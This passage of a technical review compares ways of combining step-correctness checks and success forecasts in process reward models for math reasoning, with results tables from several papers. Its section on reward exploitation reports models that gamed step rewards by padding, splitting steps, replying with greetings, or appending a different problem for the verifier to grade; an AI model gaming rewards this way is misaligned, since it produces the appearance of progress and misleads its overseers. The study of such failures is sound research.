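The two heads have their own weights w and b but share the model's billions of other weights. Each step of a training solution has two labels, one for correctness and one for future success, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Each update therefore has to account for both tasks, and the hope is that what the model learns for one also helps with the other.

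### DuaShepherd

PRM800K has correctness labels and Math-Shepherd has success labels, but neither has both. Wu and colleagues therefore used *pseudo-labels*, which are labels that a model produces. They trained a step checker on PRM800K, counting neutral steps as correct, and a forecaster on Math-Shepherd's hard labels. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then used both models to score every step of the Math-Shepherd solutions, and trained a third copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with two heads, to reproduce these scores. The procedure required no new rollouts or human labels.

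The forecaster's pseudo-labels matched the original Math-Shepherd labels with an F1 of 93.5. The checker's F1 was lower, at 79.6, when Wu and colleagues compared it with o1-mini on 1,000 solutions, so the correctness head learned from fairly noisy labels.

The final score is R × V. In the main test, each verifier chose among 64 solutions to every MATH-500 problem, from three generators of 7 billion parameters. These are the accuracies in percent:

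| Verifier | Mistral | DeepSeekMath | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checker | 47.2 | 59.4 | 80.8 |
| Separate forecaster | 47.2 | 54.4 | 82.0 |
| Separate models, multiplied | 49.8 | 60.2 | 82.4 |
| Two-head model, R only | 50.6 | 62.6 | 80.4 |
| Two-head model, V only | 50.4 | 56.0 | 82.4 |
| Two-head model, R × V | 52.6 | 62.2 | 82.4 |
| Majority vote | 36.2 | 55.6 | 84.0 |

Multiplying the separate scores helped with every generator, although it beat the better model by only 0.4 points on Qwen's solutions. The two-head model added another 2.8 points on Mistral's solutions and 2.0 on DeepSeekMath's, but nothing on Qwen's.

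On DeepSeekMath's solutions, the much weaker forecast made the product perform slightly worse than the correctness head alone. With Qwen, a simple majority vote beat every verifier. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training solutions came from older models, and note that Qwen's solutions contained Chinese text and garbled characters that the training data lacked. The garbled text may also explain why voting worked so well. A single Qwen solution was right only 54.0% of the time, against 84.0% for the vote. Such a gap would be expected if many of the failures were garbled outputs with no shared wrong answer.

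The two-head model also did better at finding the first error. These are F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checker | 61.2 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Separate forecaster | 60.3 | 27.8 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 25.3 |
| Separate models, multiplied | 74.5 | 67.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 63.0 |
| Two-head model, R × V | 78.7 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 54.9 | 65.5 |

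Oddly, a forecaster with an F1 of only 4.1 on Omni-MATH raises the checker's score there by more than four points. The threshold may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues counted a step as wrong if its score was below 0.5, whether they used a single score or the product of V and R. Multiplying R by any V below 1 therefore makes the test stricter. If V is 0.8, for example, a step needs an R of at least 0.625 to pass. This could help because verifiers trained on PRM800K tend to be too lenient on hard problems, as the earlier comparison on Omni-MATH showed. Raising the threshold for R alone might achieve some of the same gain, but the published results don't include that comparison.

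Wu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two scores on Mistral's solutions. It was 0.812 over all solutions, 0.712 among correct ones and 0.392 among incorrect ones. The lower correlation among incorrect solutions suggests that the two scores miss some of the same errors, but far from all of them.

The individual choices fit this explanation. When either the forecaster or the checker chose a wrong solution, the other often gave that solution a score near 0. Multiplying the two scores can therefore rule out many of the mistakes that each makes alone. Some correct solutions also had a low R, probably because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer.

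### BiRM

Chen and colleagues also use two heads, but they score a prefix by R + βV. They trained their model, BiRM, on about 225,000 solutions, 15 for each of about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. Training minimises the squared errors of both heads, weighted equally.

The success labels were soft Monte Carlo labels from eight rollouts per step. The correctness labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V3, used as a judge. The judge was given a reference answer, which may have influenced its verdicts on earlier steps. Its instructions reserved "correct" for steps that help solve the problem and had a separate verdict, "unnecessary", for valid but useless steps. The final labels are binary, so an unnecessary step must count as correct or incorrect. If it counts as incorrect, R partly measures usefulness as well as validity.

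Here are the MATH-500 results for the Qwen2.5-7B generator, in percent:

| Verifier | Best of 128 | Best of 256 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| PRM with the judge's labels | 60.3 | 60.1 | 58.4 |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BiRM | 62.4 | 62.3 | 63.4 |

BiRM's 5.0-point lead over the retrospective PRM at 512 solutions is the largest in the paper's 27 such comparisons. Averaged over three datasets and three sample sizes, the lead was 2.0 points for this generator, 1.1 for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the 5.0-point lead arose because the PRM did worse as the number of solutions grew. A larger batch gives an imperfect verifier more chances to overrate a wrong solution, and Chen and colleagues think using two kinds of evidence protects BiRM against this.

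The nine unexplained values of β, described earlier, are a more serious complication. Chen and colleagues present Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, as a test of generalisation to unfamiliar data, yet it has its own β values of 2.0, 3.5 and 3.5. If they picked these values by looking at test results, the comparison favours BiRM, because the PRM has no such setting to adjust. However, they didn't tune β separately for every sample size. With 128 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, the PRM slightly beat BiRM on two datasets, which could not have happened if they had been free to set β to 0 there.

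Chen and colleagues also ran beam search, where the verifier ranks unfinished solutions. Their third verifier, which they label an ORM in the main results and an OVM in the appendix, copies the final verdict to every token of the solution. It is in effect the copied-verdict forecaster of Yu, Gao and Wang. The experiment therefore compares a forecast, a check and a combination of the two. These are the accuracies with 100 candidates at each step:

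| Generator and dataset | Forecast (%) | Check (%) | BiRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gaokao2023 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gaokao2023 | 26.2 | 29.6 | 30.7 |

The forecast did better than the check on the easy GSM8K problems but worse on the harder sets, and BiRM beat both throughout the table. Across all three generators, three datasets and four search sizes, BiRM had the highest accuracy in 34 of 36 cases. Chen and colleagues report each verifier's best result among several beam sizes, so all the absolute figures are somewhat optimistic.

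Success labels can be useful even without extra rollouts. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 at 512 solutions, BiRM reached 61.1% using copied final verdicts as success labels, 62.8% using hard Monte Carlo labels and 63.4% using soft ones. The PRM reached 58.4%, so copied verdicts gave more than half of the gain that soft labels did. With Llama-3.1-8B the order was the same (44.2%, 45.4% and 45.6%).

On PRMBench, the retrospective PRM detected errors better in early steps, and the value model detected them better in later steps. BiRM outperformed both at every stage, even with a fixed weight.

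### Conditional reward modelling

*Conditional reward modelling* (CRM), the method behind the product S described earlier, was developed by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, who use both step labels and final verdicts to train a single output, h(t). This is the chance that step t leads to a wrong state if the path was sound until then. S(t) is the product of 1 − h over the steps up to t.

Suppose the model outputs h = 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 for a four-step solution. Then S is 0.90, 0.81, 0.41 and 0.36 after each successive step. The probability that the third step is the first wrong state is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41.

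Training applies different losses to right and wrong answers. For a solution of T steps with a right answer, the loss is

> −ln S(T)

For a wrong answer whose first wrong state is at step z, it is

> −ln(1 − S(T)) − ln[h(z) × S(z − 1)]

The first term lowers the score of the whole path, and the second raises the probability of an error at the labelled step. If the example above is a wrong solution with its first wrong state at step 3, the two terms are about 0.45 and 0.90.

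The labels come from Math-Shepherd, so z is the first step from which no rollout succeeded, not the first step that a reader judged false. CRM therefore links two signals that both come from final answers, rather than combining a forecast with an independent check.

The location labels still matter a great deal. Zhang, Shan and colleagues varied the share of wrong solutions for which training used the second term, and tested selection on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

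| Share with a location label | Best of 8 (%) | Best of 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| All | 53.0 | 56.6 |

Without location labels, CRM got much worse as it had more solutions to choose from, and did worse than an ordinary ORM (49.2% at 128). This is surprising, since S(T) must still match the final verdict. One possible reason is that the verdict alone doesn't determine which factor should be low. A model that lowers the factors for all steps would tend to give short solutions a higher product, whatever their quality.

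With all the labels, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH-500 in a search using 100 candidates and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 60.1% for a conventional PRM and 61.1% for PQM, the ranking method of Li and Li. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, it was slightly behind PQM (41.0% against 41.3%).

Zhang, Shan and colleagues also trained a generator with the step rewards ln(1 − h(t)). Their method follows potential-based reward shaping, a 1999 result that adding the changes in a quantity such as ln S(t) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In the four-step example, the rewards are −0.11, −0.11, −0.69 and −0.11, so the third step receives most of the penalty.

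A generator trained with CRM, without answer keys, solved 77.8% of MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for one trained with a conventional PRM and 72.0% for one trained with PQM. In the other two cases, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell and the text became longer and more repetitive. This didn't happen with CRM, and one reason may be that its step rewards can never exceed 0. An extra sentence therefore can't raise the total, whereas a conventional PRM can give a positive score to every harmless repetition.

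### Reading the solution in both directions

BiPRM, published at ACL 2026, is the model described at the start that scores every path twice, in a forward pass and a reversed pass, with the same prospective target for both. In the reversed pass, a step's score depends only on the problem and the steps after it. To combine the passes, Zhang, Gao and colleagues add a small *gate* network, which takes the hidden states from both passes and outputs a weight g between 0 and 1 for each step:

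> score = g × forward score + (1 − g) × reversed score

The gate increases the number of parameters by 0.3%. Processing every solution twice nearly doubles the computation, but the two passes can run in parallel, and the measured time per solution rose by only about 5%.

The gate learned to rely more on the reversed pass in early steps and on the forward pass in later ones. This makes sense, because at the beginning the forward pass has processed little text, while the reversed pass has processed nearly the whole solution. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained the two directions as separate models, the reversed model was also more accurate on early steps and the forward model on later ones.

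Two passes might help simply because averaging two verifiers reduces noise. To test this, Zhang, Gao and colleagues also averaged two forward models trained from different random seeds. The figures below are averages over three generators and five sample sizes on MATH500, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier:

| Verifier | Cross-entropy loss (%) | Squared-error loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One forward model | 33.4 | 36.4 |
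| Two forward models, averaged | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| Forward and reversed, averaged | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Forward and reversed, with the gate | 40.3 | 40.5 |

With cross-entropy loss, ordinary averaging accounts for 2.8 of the 6.9 points gained, reversing one pass adds 2.3, and the gate adds the remaining 1.8. With squared error, reversing adds only 0.7 points and the gate 1.5. The comparison with ordinary averaging is a stronger control than DuaShepherd or BiRM has, and it suggests that reading backwards helps beyond the gain from averaging two passes.

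BiPRM improved accuracy in all 54 combinations of verifier, loss, generator and dataset. On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 24.6 to 30.2. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report this as an average relative gain of 37.7%, but one case, where F1 went from 13.3 to 32.9, raises that average a lot.

In one of their examples, a sequence starts at 1, and each new term is twice the last plus 1. The solution correctly lists the terms 1, 3, 7 and 15, then wrongly guesses the formula 2n − 1. The forward model gave this guess a score of 1.00, while the reversed model gave it 0.29. Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute the forward model's failure to its lack of later context. But the formula gives 5 for the third term, which the solution had already listed as 7, so a competent forward checker could have rejected the guess from the text it had.

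The reversed pass also misses errors that a forward check catches. In one circle problem, the solution simplifies πr² / (2πr) = 20 to r² / r = 20, dropping the 2. The later steps follow from this mistake, and the reversed model gave the faulty step 0.63. The forward model gave it 0.01, and the gated score was 0.18. The newest step of an unfinished solution has no later text, so the reversed pass can offer little help there.

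### Letting an error be repaired

CRM treats a wrong state as permanent. If a solution states that the shirt cost $24 and later corrects this to $36, S can't rise again after the correction. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery by predicting two probabilities at each step:

- a *break* probability α, that the step introduces an error into a valid state
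- a *repair* probability β, that the step resolves an earlier error

Here β has nothing to do with the weight in BiRM. If p is the probability that the current state is valid, each step updates it by

> new p = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

The calculation starts with p = 1. If the $24 line has α = 0.9, p falls to 0.1. The next step checks the price, rejects $24 and divides by 0.4 instead. If that step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, p rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. If β were fixed at 0, p would be 0.095, and the formula would reduce to the product that CRM uses.

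This p estimates whether the argument that the solution currently relies on is sound, so it is neither R nor V as defined earlier. Just after the $24 line, p is low even if a careful completer would probably recover, so it behaves like a check. After the correction, p is high even though the prefix still contains a false line, so it no longer follows the first-error convention.

The model trains on two datasets. Human labels from a fifth of PRM800K set the targets for p at individual steps, and final verdicts from AceMath-RM set the targets for p at the last step. Each batch has three times as many solutions with final verdicts as with step labels. Because the last p depends on every earlier break and repair, correcting an error in it also changes the model's outputs for earlier steps.

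This is important for the repair probability, because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error and therefore contain almost no repairs. The model must learn what a repair looks like mainly from final verdicts. These are ambiguous, because a right answer can mean that an error was repaired, that there was never one, or that two errors cancelled out, though AceMath-RM uses a language model to filter out doubtful cases. To see what the model had learned, Gan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model judge about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. Predicted repair probabilities were generally higher where the judge found a repair.

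They then removed parts of the design. Best-of-N below is an average over six generators and five sample sizes on MATH500, beam search an average over MATH500 and Gaokao, and generator training an average over six benchmarks:

| Version | Best-of-N (%) | Beam search (%) | ProcessBench F1 | Generator training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Final verdicts only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
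| Both, without repair | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Both, verdicts can't adjust earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Full model | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Training on final verdicts alone was almost as good as training on both kinds of label for choosing among finished solutions. Using both helped error detection far more, raising it by 7.5 points over step labels alone. The repair probability mattered most in beam search, probably because a search program that can't recognise a repair may discard a path that is recovering from an error.

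The full model also beat a simpler control by 0.8 points in best-of-N and 2.3 points in generator training. Gan and colleagues trained this control, a PRM with one ordinary score per step, on both kinds of label. The full model beat the 7-billion-parameter PRM of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, which had much more step supervision, by only 0.3 points in best-of-N but by 4.0 points in the widest MATH500 search (79.8% against 75.8%).

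### What joint training adds

DuaShepherd provides the most direct comparison between joint training and multiplying the scores of separate models, but the two setups also differ in their training data. The joint model's correctness head learned from fractional pseudo-labels on the Math-Shepherd solutions, whereas the separate checker learned from human labels on PRM800K. Any advantage of the joint model could come from the new solutions or the fractional labels instead of from sharing one model.

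One experiment by Wu and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They trained a model with a single head directly on the product of the two pseudo-labels. This requires fractional labels, because a hard label of 0 from either source would make the product 0 regardless of the other label. The single-head model reached 51.4% on Mistral's solutions, compared with 49.8% for the product of two separate models' scores and 52.6% for the two-head model. On ProcessBench, their F1 scores were 64.4, 63.0 and 65.5, respectively.

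More than half of the improvement over multiplication thus appeared with a single head. The remaining 1.2 points on MATH-500 amount to six problems, well within the sampling error discussed earlier. A decisive control would be to train two separate models on the same pseudo-labels and multiply their outputs, but Wu and colleagues don't report one. Model size may matter more than either design. A 72-billion-parameter model, apparently with the same single-head set-up, reached 56.2% on MATH-500 and an F1 of 67.5.

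BiRM's main results leave the same question open, because its baselines are single verifiers, not a separate checker and forecaster added together. Chen and colleagues did use their sum to combine scores from existing open-source models without joint training. With 256 solutions, the sum reached 57.8%, against 56.6% for the PRM and 51.4% for the ORM. But that PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, so both scores were forecasts of the final answer, and the gain can't come from adding a retrospective check.

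Gan and colleagues provide the clearest sign that joint training improves the step predictions themselves, which multiplying scores can't do. When they stopped the final verdicts from adjusting earlier steps, F1 on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 61.8, even though the model combined its outputs by the same formula. The effect was smaller in DuaShepherd, where the correctness head scored 59.0 on ProcessBench, against 57.5 for the separate checker.

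A two-head model also produces both scores in one pass, using roughly half the compute of two verifiers of the same size. But because the heads share weights, retraining those weights to update the forecasts for a new generator could change the checks too. Someone who changes generators often may do better with two separate models, or may freeze the shared weights and retrain only the forecasting head.

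## Does the right combination depend on what the score is used for?

Most of the experiments so far used a combined score to choose among finished solutions. A score can also be used to guide a search, reward a model during training, or help people decide whether to rely on a solution. A wrong score causes different problems in each use, so the right weights for prospective and retrospective evidence may also differ between uses.

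### Choosing among finished solutions

For a finished solution, the forecast is a prediction of whether the answer is right. When only the answer counts, as in best-of-N selection, this prediction should have the most weight in the combined score, because a solution with wrong steps is still acceptable if its answer is right. The step check should be weighted only to the extent that it makes the prediction more accurate.

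Agreement is a cheap rival to both scores. A majority vote beat every verifier on Qwen's solutions in the DuaShepherd tests, but samples from one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so a common misreading can win the vote. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, polls different models instead. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Then Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates, and the most common answer determined the choice. Liu compared this *cross-model consensus* with four trained verifiers on the same candidates (accuracies in percent):

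| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B, an ORM | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
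| Perfect selector | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Consensus was first or tied for first on every set. But according to Liu's tests, its leads over AceMath on MATH-500 and over the larger PRM on GPQA could be due to chance. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the 20-point lead over the majority vote in 2024 amounts to six problems.

The comparison also favours the panel because the panel had fresh attempts by three other strong models, while the verifiers had only Qwen's text. On AIME 2024, the panel's own majority answer was right for 70.0% of problems, more than the 56.7% that a perfect selector could get from Qwen's candidates. On problems this hard, anyone who can run the panel would do better to take its answer directly than to use it to choose among Qwen's. On MATH-500, the panel was slightly more accurate as a selector (96.6%) than with its own answers (95.6%).

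The panel writes four full solutions per problem, whereas a conventional PRM processes each candidate only once. Liu reduces the computation by querying two models first and the other two only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, this took 2.2 calls per problem and kept the full panel's accuracy of 95.6%.

Consensus works because different models make different mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 across families. Its blind spot is a mistake that all the models share:

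> P(all M models give the same wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M are wrong)

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. Suppose four models are each wrong on 30% of problems and s is 0.5. They all agree on a wrong answer 0.05% of the time if their failures are independent, and 1.9% of the time if they always fail on the same problems. Liu measured rates of 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. The rate was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than on GPQA, although Liu describes it as near zero on competition mathematics.

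In some of the GPQA cases, every model reported a quantity in the usual textbook unit instead of the one the question required. Agreement can't reveal such an error, but checking the steps against the question's wording might, so R could add most to a vote in these cases. Proofs have no final answers to compare, so this kind of consensus doesn't apply to them.

### Searching over unfinished solutions

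A score that guides a search has to rank a valid path with prospects above a valid dead end. In the shirt problem, "The shirt costs $14.40 and the discount is 60%" and "0.4 times the original price is $14.40" both have R = 1. With the careless completer, their forecasts are 0.50 and 0.95. Only the forecast can rank the second line higher, so it should get more weight than R. Some weight on R can still help by correcting a forecast that missed an error, which would fit BiRM's beam search results.

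Even an exact forecast leaves a question about what to keep. Suppose a search program has two prefixes with V = 0.60 and V = 0.30, and the next step takes the first down to 0.55 and the second up to 0.50. If there is room for only one, ranking by V keeps the prefix that has just got worse. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, want the ranking to reflect the step's *progress* as well, which is V after the step minus V before it:

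> score = V + α × progress

It isn't obvious that the second prefix should rank higher. If the generator finished each path once, the first would still succeed more often. The argument for progress is that the search keeps sampling and selecting, so a varied set of improving prefixes may lead further than several versions of the one currently most likely to succeed.

Setlur and colleagues measure V with the generator but progress with a different completer, the *prover*. One possible prover is the generator with perfect best-of-K selection, whose success rate is 1 − (1 − V)^K, the same formula as for a hard label. Suppose a step raises the generator's V from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's progress is 0.25. With K = 32, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the step's progress is only 0.03. A prover that can succeed from nearly anywhere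 barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones. In their tests with a 2-billion-parameter generator, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. A 27-billion-parameter generator did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as prover.

Setlur and colleagues found that this search was 8% to 10% more accurate on MATH than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions. Both terms of the score are forecasts, so the search achieved this gain without checking whether the steps were valid.

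As in best-of-N, a verifier can do worse when it has more candidates to choose from. Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran beam search on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B and varied the number of candidates (accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs):

| Verifier | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 38.1 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| Implicit PRM | 37.1 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| Conventional PRM | 37.9 | 39.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
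| PQM | 39.2 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Conditional reward model | 40.2 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 41.0 |

The ORM and the implicit PRM, which derives its step scores from final verdicts alone, were both less accurate with 100 candidates than with four. The smaller declines in the table could be noise. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ORM kept improving up to 100 candidates, so a wide search does not always make a weak verifier less accurate. The declines are still a reason to check a verifier, and choose the weight on R, with the number of candidates that will be used in practice.

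### Why adding up step scores rewards length

In reinforcement learning, an answer check gives the generator only one reward for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long, which makes rewards for individual steps attractive. Pan and colleagues write the usual objective as the sum of these step rewards.

If each reward is a raw score between 0 and 1, adding steps can only raise the sum. Suppose a solution to the shirt problem consists of the correct equation and then the answer, with V = 0.95 and V = 1, for a total of 1.95. If the model first restates the data ten times, and V is 0.50 after each restatement, the total rises to 6.95 although the answer is no better. Raw step checks reward this padding even more, because every restatement is valid and scores 1.

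A logarithmic step reward such as ln R, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as an option, reverses the incentive. Because ln R is never positive, each doubtful step lowers the total, so the generator scores higher by writing fewer of them.

Rewarding progress removes the incentive in both directions. If V₀ is the forecast for the bare problem, the rewards for T steps add up to

> (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

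Every forecast except the first and the last cancels. In the shirt example, V₀ is 0.50. The equation scores 0.45, the answer scores 0.05 and the ten restatements score 0, for a total of 0.50.

This is a case of *potential-based shaping*, the 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that conditional reward modelling draws on. Shaping adds the change in some function Φ of the prefix to the original reward. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total becomes

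> original reward + Φ(finished solution) − Φ(problem)

The problem is the same for every attempt, so Φ(problem) can't change which solution is best. Φ(finished solution) must not change it either, so designers usually set it to 0 for every solution. If they use a verifier's score instead, the generator can still gain by ending with a solution the verifier overrates.

That caveat applies to conditional reward modelling. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues train without answer keys, the original reward is 0 and the total is ln S(T), the verifier's own score for the finished solution. The shaping theorem therefore does not protect against a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A combined score such as R × V could also serve as Φ, but it would have the same weakness at the end of the solution.

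Setlur and colleagues keep the answer check and add α times the progress. Measuring progress with the generator itself would change nothing, because the standard training method already credits each step with its effect on the generator's chance of success. They therefore need a different prover here too. They also credit each step only with its own progress, because adding the progress of later steps would cancel the prover's terms and leave only the outcome. As a result, the shaping guarantee doesn't cover their method, and a prover that ranks steps very differently from the generator could push training in the wrong direction.

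The method raised accuracy on MATH by more than 7% over training on outcome rewards alone, for generators of 2 and 9 billion parameters, and it needed about a sixth of the training samples to reach the same accuracy. Training on raw forecasts from a strong prover failed badly because the generator learned only to rephrase the question, which a strong prover can solve just as well as the original.

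### How models exploit step rewards

Training that raises the reward without improving the solutions is called *reward hacking*. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) produced reward hacking with a retrospective verifier trained on PRM800K. Suppose a model writes two steps of opening remarks and then attempts a solution, and the verifier scores the three steps 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 (its scores can be negative). If a step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, the steps get 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. Training then encourages the opening remarks and discourages the attempt. In their runs, the model learned to discuss problems without solving them, and training collapsed by step 25.

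Their remedy is to give the lowest step reward, here −0.5, to each step up to the worst one, and nothing to later steps. The credit then no longer grows with the number of steps. This kept training stable until about training step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and still earned high rewards. A greeting contains no mathematical error, so the failure shows the limits of using a step check as a reward as much as a fault in the verifier. A check of the final answer would have given these replies 0.

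Cheng and colleagues then added answer checks for a tenth of the training problems, which stabilised the runs. These are average accuracies over five benchmarks, in percent:

| Starting model | Step rewards | Answer checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best each time, although almost all of its lead over step rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from solving nine more problems on one small contest set. Answer checks also have gaps. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards, long and repetitive solutions with correct answers began to pass the check, and training collapsed within five steps.

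Other ways of turning step scores into rewards can also be exploited. According to *ScalePRM* (2025), models rewarded for their average step score split easy operations into many steps. A solution with one wrong step in four averages 0.75, but splitting the three correct steps into fifteen raises the average to 0.94. Under another rule, models put the whole solution into a single step. Some appended a different problem, which the verifier then graded instead of the real one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model being trained to write critiques raised its process reward by repeating the same critique, while its outcome reward fell.

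Several recent studies address this problem by giving priority to the outcome. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains a model to edit videos with software tools. With a fixed weight on process rewards, the model kept gathering evidence and often failed to commit to a result. Lowering that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely prevented this, but the average score on the first three task types was only slightly higher than with outcome rewards alone (0.568 versus 0.559).

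Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, compared several ways of mixing the two. Their process reward is the share of *consensus nodes* that a solution reaches, meaning intermediate results that correct solutions have in common. It is neither a forecast nor a check of every step, but it shows how the mixing rule affects length. These are results for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Length, easy | Length, hard |
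|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 58.4 | 357 | 1,761 |
| Equal average of outcome and nodes | 60.6 | 2,219 | 5,755 |
| Higher of outcome and nodes | 59.6 | 736 | 2,428 |
| Nodes first, then outcome only | 66.6 | 502 | 2,659 |

A model trained on the average of the node and outcome scores can always gain by mentioning one more node, and its solutions to easy problems became six times as long. Taking the higher of the two scores gives every right answer full marks, so mentioning more nodes can't raise a right answer's score. But a wrong answer that reaches every node also gets full marks, which seems to be a flaw in the formula. The most accurate model trained on nodes for one epoch and on outcomes after that.

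Published training recipes mostly rely on outcome rewards. Yan and colleagues call outcome-based training the dominant approach to reasoning, and Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Neither statement covers the unpublished methods of closed laboratories. Where a program can check answers, the evidence favours making that check the main reward and using progress rewards as an aid early in training. Proofs are the clearest exception, because the main reward has to come from judging whether the proof is valid, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

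### Accepting a solution that people will rely on

Someone who must accept or reject a solution can set a minimum validity score, such as R ≥ 0.9, and reject anything below it regardless of the forecast. Or they can set the threshold on a combined score, where a high chance of a right answer can make up for a doubtful step.

The pass mark suits people who will reuse the reasoning, such as a tax adviser who may apply the same argument to the next client or a student who may copy the method. Hu and colleagues argue that users in law and science can't trust a conclusion that rests on invalid steps, even if it is true. LogicTrack applies its threshold while the model is still writing, so that nobody acts on a flawed step before it is checked. The threshold has to be higher than λ to stop every step that the solver refutes, because such a step still scores λ if it passes the fidelity check.

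A combined score suits people who need only the answer. Which rule is right depends on how bad it is to get a right answer from faulty reasoning. Suppose a valid solution is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and a right answer with an invalid step is worth u. If R and V are both calibrated for the finished solution, accepting it is worth on average

> R + u(V − R) − c(1 − V)

Here are two solutions with c = 4:

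| Value of a right answer by invalid steps | R = 0.30, V = 0.97 | R = 0.85, V = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, as good as a valid solution | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| u = 0, worthless but harmless | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| u = −4, as bad as a wrong answer | −2.50 | 0.25 |

When u = 1, R drops out of the formula and only the answer matters. When u = −c, V drops out, and the user should accept a solution if R is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 here. The answer-only rule and the pass mark on R are therefore extreme cases of the same formula, and a weighted sum is right for values of u in between. The weights depend on how harmful each error is, not on which weights select the most right answers on a benchmark.

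A strict pass mark rejects many sound solutions if the checker is noisy. With LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini answered 78.5% of questions correctly, averaged over eight benchmarks. On a stricter measure, which seems to require a right answer and a pass for every step, it scored 46.6%. If the measure does require both, a user who insisted on full verification would reject about two in five of the right answers. Many of the rejected solutions may be sound, because LogicTrack probably leaves many sound steps unverified.

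If a checker wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, a sound twenty-step solution passes only 67% of the time. Strong independent evidence for the answer, such as agreement among several models, can then suggest that a flag was a false alarm. On MATH-500, Liu's four models all agreed on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those, but on GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. A right answer is also weaker evidence of sound steps on hard problems, as the ProcessBench annotations showed.

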